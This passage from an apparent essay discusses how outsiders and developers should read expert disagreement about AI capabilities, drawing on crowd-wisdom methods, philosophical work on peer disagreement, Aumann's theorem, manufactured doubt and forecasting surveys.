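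The method works only if people are right more often than not. If the first doctor were right only 40% of the time, the better colleague would agree in 42% of cases and the worse one in 48%, and the ranking would flip. Even in a competent group, the method fails on cases where the majority is wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that trusting the more confident of two people made decisions worse in such cases, because people's confidence follows how common their answer is and not whether it is correct.

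### Surprisingly popular answers

A lone expert who knows something the rest don't will be outvoted and will barely move an average. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to pick out such an expert's answer without knowing who the expert is. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

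Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90 of 100 people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 would if it were not. Suppose also that everyone knows both figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely.

- Each of the 60 who lean towards yes now thinks it 60% likely that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 yes votes.
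- Each of the 40 who lean towards no thinks it only 20% likely, and predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66.
- The average prediction is 73 yes votes and 27 no votes. The actual count is 60 to 40, so "no" did better than expected, and "no" is correct.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions on topics including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It cut errors by 48% on the state capitals and by 14% on general knowledge.

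The art questions are closest to a dispute over a capability threshold. Art professionals judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this repetition, in effect lowering the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from half to about a quarter.

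AI staff who have watched many earlier models fall short of a threshold share a similar presumption. Suppose 18 of them answer and one says the new model can replace a junior colleague. If they had predicted, on average, that 2% would say yes, the actual 5.6% would make "yes" the surprisingly popular answer. But I would not trust the method when the result depends on a single vote, since one person misreading the question could produce it. The method also can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If all the available tests are misleading, the answer that best fits them will be wrong too.

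### Extremizing

Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%. If each forecaster has only part of the evidence, each will sensibly stay closer to 50% than someone who had all of it. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%.

Suppose three experts would each have said 50% before seeing any evidence that a model can do a job. Each then runs a separate test, and they say 60%, 70% and 80%. The simple average is 70%. Expressed as odds, their answers are 1.5 to 1, 2.33 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the tests are independent, the evidence can be combined by multiplying these odds, which gives 14 to 1, or 93%. This is higher than any of the experts' estimates, and it is right because each expert had seen only one of the three tests.

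If all three had watched the same test but read it differently, multiplying their odds would count that test three times, and an answer near 70% would be better. Most panels fall somewhere between sharing all their evidence and sharing none. In practice, the person combining the forecasts averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a number chosen from past questions. Here a multiplier of 1 gives 71%, 2 gives 85% and 3 gives 93%. Satopää and colleagues, in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), tested a formula of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it outperformed several widely used methods.

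Choosing the multiplier means judging how much evidence the experts share, which is hard without a record of past questions. Extremizing also leaves a panel's average unchanged if it is exactly 50%, because that average favors neither answer.

### Reading a split panel on an AI system

On the panel described earlier, five experts say there is a 5% chance that a model can do a dangerous task and five say 95%. A believer in averaging would say 50%, which is much safer than trusting one of the ten at random. Whether or not the model can do the task, a randomly chosen expert has an average squared error of 0.4525, while the panel's average has a squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.2025 is the variance of the ten estimates. Before settling on 50%, the believer would also ask what each expert had tested and how each expected the others to answer.

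When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, high and low errors can cancel because the true figure, such as 1,197 pounds, can fall between the guesses. Errors can't cancel this way when experts estimate the probability that a model meets a stated standard. If the model meets it, all ten experts put the probability too low, and if it does not, all ten put it too high. Averaging still lowers the squared error, but only because squaring penalises confident wrong estimates so heavily. The developer must then release the model or hold it back, and an average of 50% doesn't settle which without a view of how bad each mistake would be.

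Asking experts for a quantity instead of a verdict avoids part of this problem, because their errors can then fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, and five experts estimate that a model multiplies the pace by 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 3.0 and 3.5. A yes/no vote would put the model below the threshold by three to two, while the mean estimate of 2.2 would put it above.

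The median, 1.8, puts it below again. The choice between mean and median can matter a lot when a few answers are very high. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues, students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density had a mean of 2,644 people per square kilometre and a median of 130, while the true figure was 184. A developer that plans to average its experts' estimates should therefore choose the kind of average before seeing them, because otherwise it could pick the one that gives the result it wants.

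## The philosophical case that disagreement is evidence about reliability

Averaging treats each expert's answer as fixed, but experts can also react to one another's answers. Philosophers have asked how someone should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and able, reaches a different conclusion. One common answer is that the disagreement is evidence that somebody has made a mistake, and that each peer should take seriously the chance that the mistake is their own. The two peers can recognize this without hearing each other's arguments, and so can an outsider.

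### The restaurant bill

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, made the case with an example about splitting a restaurant bill. You and four friends go out to dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly, regardless of who drank more wine. You work out the shares in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. Over years of doing this, the two of you have usually got the same answer, and when you haven't, each of you has been right equally often. Tonight, neither of you is more tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual.

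Christensen concludes that you should now think $45 about as likely as $43. If you argued that your friend must have slipped because the shares are $43, your friend could make the same argument about you. Christensen therefore proposed a rule, now called Independence, that you shouldn't rely on the disputed reasoning when you judge how likely the other person is to be right. Before the bill came, you would have said that either of you was equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement, and under this rule, getting $43 gives you no reason to change your mind.

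This holds even if $43 is correct. Suppose a doctor calculates a dose and then learns that he was under the influence of a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. He has to get the dose checked, even if he later turns out to be among the other 1%.

A peer's answer can greatly change how confident an expert should be. Suppose two experts each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18% of questions, and each then has only a 50% chance of being right. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. So conciliation, the view that people should move toward their peers' opinions, doesn't always mean averaging the two levels of confidence. Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009) describes a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally good colleague has independently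 reached 96%. The first doctor should become more confident, even though the average is below 97%.

Just as the spread of forecasts sets a lower bound on forecasters' typical error, disagreement sets a minimum on how often experts are wrong. If two people disagree on 40% of yes/no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 40%, because one of them is mistaken each time. Christensen describes a similar argument about whole fields. Reliable methods tend to produce agreement, so persistent disagreement on a field's main questions suggests that the people in it are not forming their beliefs reliably. (The field he had in mind was philosophy.)

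You can sometimes keep your answer when someone disagrees. If your friend had said $450, more than the entire bill, you could ignore it, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic and your friend has evidently not done it. The case is harder if you have checked $43 repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and your friend, who seemed to be doing the same, keeps getting $45. Many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence, which seems to violate Independence, since your only reason to suspect your friend is your own answer. Christensen argues that it need not. Two people who had really done all that checking would almost never disagree, so something odd has probably happened, such as a joke, a lie or a mental lapse, and you can rule those out more easily for yourself than for your friend.

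### How far each side should move

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga generalized the verdict on such cases into a rule called the equal weight view. On this view, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking the question through, of being right in such a disagreement. With a peer, that chance is 50%. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected to be right in 80% of your hot-day disagreements, then your confidence that you are right on a hot day should be 80%.

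Elga's main argument imagines that you and a friend disagree about which horse won each of a hundred close two-horse races, and that you never learn the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own judgement each time, you could conclude that you had called about 70 races correctly and your friend about 30, and so that you were the better judge. It is absurd that you could learn this without checking any results.

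The usual objection to equal weight is that it would leave people with no convictions, since intelligent people disagree about almost every interesting question. Elga replied that opponents in such disputes often don't regard each other as peers. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and much else, and each thinks the other is wrong about most of it. If they set all of that aside, neither would have a clear opinion of the other's judgement. Disagreements about AI can be linked in the same way. A researcher who thinks language models only imitate their training text may also distrust the tests that impress a colleague. Elga's reply gives the disputants a reason to keep their convictions, but it doesn't help an outsider who has no views on the surrounding questions.

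Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objected that equal weight ignores the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. Under equal weight both should move to 50%, so the careful reader has to move as far as the careless one. If the evidence supports 30% and two people misread it as 70% and 90%, they can settle on 80% and call that reasonable only because each has met someone who made a similar mistake.

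On Kelly's own account, the total evidence view, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people make of it, with no fixed formula for weighting them. He imagines a mathematician who shows a valid proof to a series of colleagues, each of whom independently rejects it. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. But a sound proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's mistake shouldn't cancel it. As more people judge the evidence independently, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh it. Kelly had earlier taken a harder line, holding in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not in itself undermine your view.

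Christensen answered that conciliation concerns only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. Responding well to that opinion doesn't correct an earlier mistake, so the person who misread the original evidence still has a reason to revise that the other lacks. This brings the two camps fairly close, and they are closer still on what an outsider should believe. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally informed people say 20% and 80% can do no better than 50%.

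### Does conciliation undermine itself?

In 2009, Christensen thought philosophers were about evenly divided over conciliation. If so, conciliation implies that its own supporters should not be confident in it. But if they become less confident in it, they should presumably conciliate less in every dispute, including this one, so it is unclear how confident they should be. Elga argued that a basic rule of reasoning must not recommend its own rejection, because anyone following it would then have contradictory instructions. He therefore exempted the rule from itself, so that people should conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement.

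Christensen gave a different answer, which avoids that special exemption. He compared conciliation with a much weaker rule, that if you have thought casually about something for ten minutes, and many better-informed people who have studied it at length independently and unanimously reject your conclusion, you should become less confident. Hardly anyone would deny this rule, yet it too would tell you to doubt the rule itself if enough experts rejected it. Any view short of never listening to anyone has this feature, so the feature can't show that conciliation is false. Christensen accepted the remaining drawback, which is that supporters of conciliation should not be confident that it is correct while other philosophers are so divided about it.

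### Aumann's theorem

The philosophers relied largely on judgements about particular cases. The game theorist Robert Aumann had already reached a related conclusion mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. Each then learns something different and updates correctly. If the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

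Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and two players each estimate the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. Maria learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1.

1. Maria knows the card is low, so she says 1/2. Tom learns nothing from this, because she would also have said 1/2 if it were high.
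2. Tom knows it is not the 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, so he says 1/3. This tells Maria that the card is not the 4, which she already knew.
3. Maria says 1/2 again. If she had been holding out for a high card, Tom's answer would have left only the 3, and she would now say 0. Tom can therefore rule out the 3.
4. Tom is left with 1 and 2, and he too says 1/2.

Tom changed his mind because Maria did not change hers. After the second step, each knew the other's opinion and they still disagreed, which was possible because their opinions were not yet common knowledge.

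The general proof applies the same idea to the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between Maria and Tom, which at the end of the game is cards 1 and 2. If Maria's opinion is common knowledge, she must hold the same opinion whatever her private information within that set, or Tom would have to allow that she might hold a different one. The event's probability given the whole set is an average of the opinions she could hold within it, and since these are all the same, her opinion equals that probability. The same is true of Tom's opinion. Because they share a prior, that probability is the same for both of them, so their opinions are equal.

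Experts on AI often know one another's published views and still disagree, so at least one of the theorem's conditions fails for them. Their opinions may never have become common knowledge in the strict sense. They may not state their real opinions, or may suspect one another of not doing so, perhaps because of what they stand to gain. They may reason badly, or think others do. Or they may have started from different priors, for example if one expert assumes that new models usually perform as their developers describe and another that they usually don't. The theorem doesn't identify which condition failed or which expert is responsible.

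Philosophers disagree about whether different priors make a disagreement harmless. Christensen describes two doctors with the same evidence about a dangerously ill patient. One is 65% confident in the simpler diagnosis, and the other is 65% confident in the one that fits the data better. Calling both reasonable becomes harder if treating the first diagnosis is excruciatingly painful, because the first doctor could hardly order that treatment while conceding that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion equally well. Kelly thinks that more than one response to the same evidence can be reasonable, especially when the difference is small.

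Agreement can also be less informative than it looks. Suppose two coins are tossed, and Maria sees one while Tom sees the other. Asked how likely it is that the coins match, both say 50%. They learn nothing by sharing these estimates, but they would settle the question by telling each other what they saw. A panel whose ten members all say 50% could be in the same position, so its members should compare evidence as well as estimates before anyone assumes they have nothing to learn from one another.

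### How an outsider can judge between experts

Most people who rely on experts are not their peers and can't evaluate their evidence. For an outsider to settle the question directly is unpromising, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out, because training gives the experts a significant edge. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, instead asked how an outsider could judge which expert to trust, and listed five sources of evidence:

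- **The experts' arguments.** An outsider who can't follow the technical claims may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Speed and polish are poor guides, because a skilled debater can have both without knowing more.
- **Agreement from other experts.**
- **Appraisals of the experts by others who know the field.** These include degrees and professional credentials.
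- **Interests and biases.** An entire field can share a bias, in which case asking more of its members won't reveal it.
- **Track records.** Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can check.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five. They suit disputes about AI fairly well, since an outsider who can't tell whether a model will be able to do a certain job next year may be able to see then whether it does. But the outsider needs many such predictions from the same expert, on similar questions, before the new dispute has to be settled.

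Counting the experts on each side is easier, but Goldman showed that it can add nothing. Suppose an outsider starts with no view on a yes/no question, and the first expert is right 80% of the time. That expert's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1. When a second expert also says yes, the outsider should multiply the odds by

chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

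| How the second expert reached "yes" | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the first | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Checked the first's reasoning, and would catch half of any errors | 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Worked alone, and is also right 80% of the time | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if it is equally likely whether the first expert is right or wrong. Even a second expert who agrees only 40% of the time in both cases leaves the odds at 4 to 1. A minority can therefore have the stronger case. If two experts work independently and say yes, while five say no but four of them copied the fifth, the odds are 16 to 4 in favour of the two.

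It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether experts formed their opinions independently. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Each group had presumably learned its view from its teachers, so its size is weak evidence about which side is right. An outsider should be similarly wary of treating AI researchers' opinions as independent when they learned to judge models in the same laboratory.

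### A range instead of a midpoint

An outsider with no good way to choose between the experts might keep all their probabilities instead of combining them into one number, as Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler proposed in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). If one expert says 20% and another says 80%, the outsider keeps both, and the range from 20% to 80% shows the disagreement that a midpoint of 50% would hide.

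Elkin and Wheeler also argued that averaging experts' probabilities can lose something the experts agree on. Suppose two experts estimate whether a model can do each of two tasks, and both think that success at one has no bearing on success at the other. The first gives each task a 10% chance, and so gives both together 1%. The second gives each 90%, and both together 81%. The averages are 50% for each task and 41% for both. Someone who adopts these averages and then learns that the model has done the first task must raise the chance of the second from 50% to 82%, although both experts said it should not change. Keeping the two sets of probabilities separate avoids this. An outsider might reasonably want to raise the chance, however, because the model's success is also evidence that the second expert is the better judge.

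The main difficulty with a range is deciding how to act on it. Suppose a developer withholds any model with more than a 30% chance of being able to do a dangerous task, and its experts' answers run from 5% to 95%. Because the limit falls inside that range, the developer has to pick the top, the bottom or some point between, which is the choice the range was meant to avoid. A range also doesn't show how many experts hold each view, so a panel split nine to one has the same range as a panel split five to five, and one careless expert can make it very wide. It also leaves out the confidence that agreement adds. The two doctors who were 96% and 97% sure should both end up above 97%, outside their own range. So a range is a good way to report a disagreement, but a developer still needs a separate rule for acting on it.

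### What an outsider can conclude

If ten experts split seven to three on a yes/no question, at least three of them are wrong, so an outsider has good reason not to adopt the opinion of whichever expert is easiest to reach or sounds most certain. The split doesn't show that the evidence is weak, because one side may have misread strong evidence, as in Kelly's examples. Nor does it imply a 50% chance that the answer is yes, unless the outsider considers the two sides equally reliable and knows nothing else that bears on the question. Even then, what to do about the model depends on how bad a mistake in each direction would be.

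Disputes about capability also differ from the restaurant case, where the two friends were working from the same bill and $43 and $45 couldn't both be right. One evaluator's success and 17 others' failures can all be reported truthfully, because failing to bring out an ability doesn't show that it is absent. So before counting how many people are on each side, an outsider should find out whether a lone dissenter, like the one among Anthropic's 18 staff, is reporting a success or only a different impression of the same results. If the success holds up when others examine it, the 17 failures hardly count against it, but if it turns out to depend on a scoring trick, the dissenter has lost the main reason for dissenting.

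## The case that disagreement tells us about the experts, not the system

Some people think most expert disagreement about AI reflects who the experts are and what they stand to gain. On this view, the spread of opinion would look much the same if the system were stronger or weaker. An outsider who questions a lone dissenter, for example, may find that the dissenter has a different employer, audience or training from the other experts, but no new result.

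### Interests and selection

AI developers gain when investors and customers believe their systems are powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a suggestion in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims come with "at least one eye on marketing". Critics have interests too. A researcher known for exposing the limits of language models loses standing if those limits disappear, and one who raises money to guard against dangerous AI will raise less if the systems turn out to be weak. Journalists looking for a clash tend to quote people with opposing extreme views, so readers can get the impression that hardly anyone holds a moderate one.

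The people who run AI companies make bolder forecasts than most experts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) compared such claims with the answers of a panel of 339 experts, whose median forecast was that US white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030.

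Interests do not seem to explain most of the disagreement, because the answers of experts with different kinds of employer rarely differed significantly. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts on the panel still disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to bring in at least half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between the experts and the other half to their individual uncertainty.

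Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found the same pattern among 69 economists, 52 AI company staff and policy researchers, and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. Among the company staff and policy researchers, the middle half of estimates for the chance of slow AI progress up to 2030 ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

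These results count against the simple version of the argument, that people believe whatever their employer needs them to. They don't rule out the influence of subtler interests, because a job title is a crude guide to someone's investments or reputation. The people who answer long surveys may also differ from those who argue in public. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey.

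Occupation seems to matter more when the question is about danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. But only seven safety researchers seem to have answered, since their averages on all nine survey statements are multiples of one seventh, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. It is also unclear whether the job shaped the belief, since people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety research. Contrary to the stereotype, industry staff were the least inclined of the three groups to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

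### Manufactured doubt

Interested parties can also create the appearance of disagreement on purpose. The best-documented case is that of the American tobacco industry. In the early 1950s, a widely read magazine article and an experiment on mice persuaded many Americans that cigarettes cause cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the big tobacco companies agreed to respond with research of their own. They set up a research committee, led by a prominent geneticist, that funded and publicised work that went against the growing consensus. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed this history from company documents in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and found that the industry's own research had already linked smoking to disease. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*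 (2025) recounts how fossil fuel companies later used similar methods against climate science.

The tobacco companies could delay regulation just by keeping the controversy going, without winning the argument or faking any results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether true findings alone could mislead people who reason well.

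In the model, an old treatment works half the time. A new one works slightly more often, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Scientists who favour the new treatment test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results but passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

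Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a margin of one success. But by chance, about five of the 20 studies will have more failures than successes, with about 16 more failures than successes in total. The propagandist forwards those five. A policy maker who also listens to ten of the scientists gets a margin of about ten successes from them and 16 failures from the propagandist, and concludes that the old treatment is probably better.

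The table shows how confident a policy maker would be that the new treatment is better after one such round, starting from 25%.

| Scientists the policy maker listens to | Without a propagandist | With a propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 48% | 4% |
| 10 of 20 | 71% | 9% |
| 15 of 20 | 87% | 22% |
| 20 of 20 | 95% | 43% |

Part of the effect comes from the policy maker counting the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. In this example, the policy maker has to listen to at least 16 scientists to move towards the truth, but only nine if they notice the repeats. Larger studies help even more. A study with 100 patients points the wrong way about 13% of the time, but one with 1,000 patients does so less than 0.1% of the time, which leaves the propagandist almost no misleading studies to forward.

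Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. US broadcasters worked under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

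A model can't prove that this is what delayed tobacco regulation, and the policy makers in this one are unusually trusting, since they never ask why one source sends only bad news. But it does show that an outsider can see a deep split where there is none, because the results in the table come from a community of scientists who nearly all end up agreeing.

Money can produce a real split among experts too, if it goes to scientists whose methods already give convenient answers. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of heart drugs that did well in studies of whether they reduced irregular heartbeats. Later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded the first kind of study and not the second, and no scientist had to be dishonest for that funding to split the experts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns of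 the same effect in research on technology companies, where a company can benefit from funding research even if it only convinces regulators that a controversy continues.

The comparison with tobacco fits AI capability less closely. Tobacco companies wanted people to doubt that smoking was harmful, whereas an AI developer may want investors to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. Knowing that a developer has an interest therefore doesn't tell an outsider which way its claims lean. Selective reporting also works less well when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one verified success outweighs any number of reported failures. But when the question is how reliably the model does it, true but selected failures can mislead just as the propagandist's five studies do.

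### Probabilities without a foundation

Even experts with no stake in the answer could produce a meaningless spread of estimates if they have nothing to base their numbers on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works for this question.

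One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves the forecaster's record of being right about other things as the reason to trust an estimate.

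Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is very weak evidence of how they handle rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Telling the two apart by their scores would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Those figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule, but no forecasting tournament comes close to that number.

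In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. If so, averaging the answers won't cancel the errors, because the forecasters share them.

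Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in defense of forecasting in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others keep track of who has been right about AI progress. A reader of the original essay raised a different problem. If the numbers are worthless, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want governments to limit people's freedom. That is a political view, and someone who thinks the burden lies with the developers could accept everything they say about probability and reach the opposite conclusion.

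The argument is much weaker for capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do can be checked within a few years, so forecasters can build a track record. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

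Some forecasts can be tested much sooner. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

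Some capability thresholds are easy to check many times over, such as whether a model can finish a three-hour programming task. Others, such as replacing a company's entire research staff, would be crossed once, if at all, and experts may argue over whether it has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same difficulty in a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. They agree with the forecasters' answer of 96%, but only because the question defines intelligence by performance in university exams. They think this definition makes the question nearly useless for policy.

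### Division as a sign of an immature field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, also attribute the disagreement to gaps in the experts' knowledge. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, they compare AI research to alchemy. Practitioners can get impressive results without a theory of why their methods work, so they have no shared way to settle arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. In AI, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern systems now warn of the dangers, while the third dismisses them.

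Yudkowsky and Soares say that the immaturity of AI as a field shouldn't reassure us, because developers grow their systems by training them and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. Immaturity is usually more reassuring in other fields. For example, physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb.

Disagreement is therefore evidence of how well people understand the system, not of what the system can do. That could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on experts' assurances. But a deep split is evidence that a field is immature only to the extent that mature fields don't have such splits.

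The two examples don't establish that. Manhattan Project scientists surveyed about thermonuclear war would have been judging a weapon meant to destroy, which is easier than judging whether a general-purpose technology will turn out to be dangerous. Three people are also a tiny sample. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Three people picked at random from a field with that much agreement would split two to one in favour 41% of the time.

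Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*. They searched for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversial" in about 118 million sentences that cite other research, taken from nearly four million papers published between 2000 and 2015. Two people checked a sample of about 50 sentences from each of 65 searches, and the team kept the 23 searches in which both checkers accepted at least 80% of the sample as real disagreement. Those 23 searches matched 0.31% of the citing sentences.

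| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The ranking fits the idea that fields with strong theories argue less. So does the trend in the physical sciences and engineering, where the rate fell from one sentence in 529 to one in 809 over the period. But rates were high in palaeontology and in parts of geology and astronomy, which are old fields with plenty of theory. Many of the most disputed papers concerned how one ancient piece of the Earth's crust, the North China Craton, formed. Geologists can't rerun the distant past, so they must argue from the traces that remain. Lamers and colleagues also cite the sociologist Stephen Cole, who earlier found no evidence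 that researchers in the "hard" sciences agreed more than those in the "soft" ones.

A persistent split may therefore mean that a field lacks a theory or that it can't run the decisive experiment. The second explanation fits disagreements about future AI systems, which nobody can test yet, but not disagreements about an existing model, because anyone with access can run more experiments. If experts stay divided over an existing model after sharing their results, Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation becomes more plausible, as does the possibility that the experts mean different things by the same words.

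### What intensity tracks

Lamers and colleagues counted sentences in which scientists mention a disagreement, but did not measure how angry the scientists were. A polite note that two studies differ counts as much as an attack. The method also misses quarrels at conferences and on social media, and it sometimes counts a study of political debates as a debate among scholars. No comparable count exists for intensity, so the evidence on what intensity correlates with is indirect.

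Within each broad area of natural science, the topics closest to social questions tended to have the most disagreement. Health policy had more than most of medicine, and transport research had the most in mathematics and computer science. Academic custom also matters. Scholars in many humanities fields routinely present their arguments as attacks on earlier ones, so the same difference of opinion would sound fiercer there than in an engineering journal. Both findings suggest that an argument over whether a model can replace human workers will be more heated than one over whether it can predict the weather, even if the evidence is equally good.

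Disagreement can become heated because people have something at stake, as with tobacco, or because their views are part of their identity. Narayanan and Kapoor say that among people who work on AI safety, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Field notes that online opponents now call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". In Field's survey, people who thought AI risks were overstated also tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals, and that people could always switch off a misbehaving one. People may hold these beliefs together to show that they belong to a group, or equally because the beliefs follow from one consistent view of the technology. We can't tell which from the correlations alone.

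Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from safety research. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so this doesn't show that reading more would make the others worry more. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

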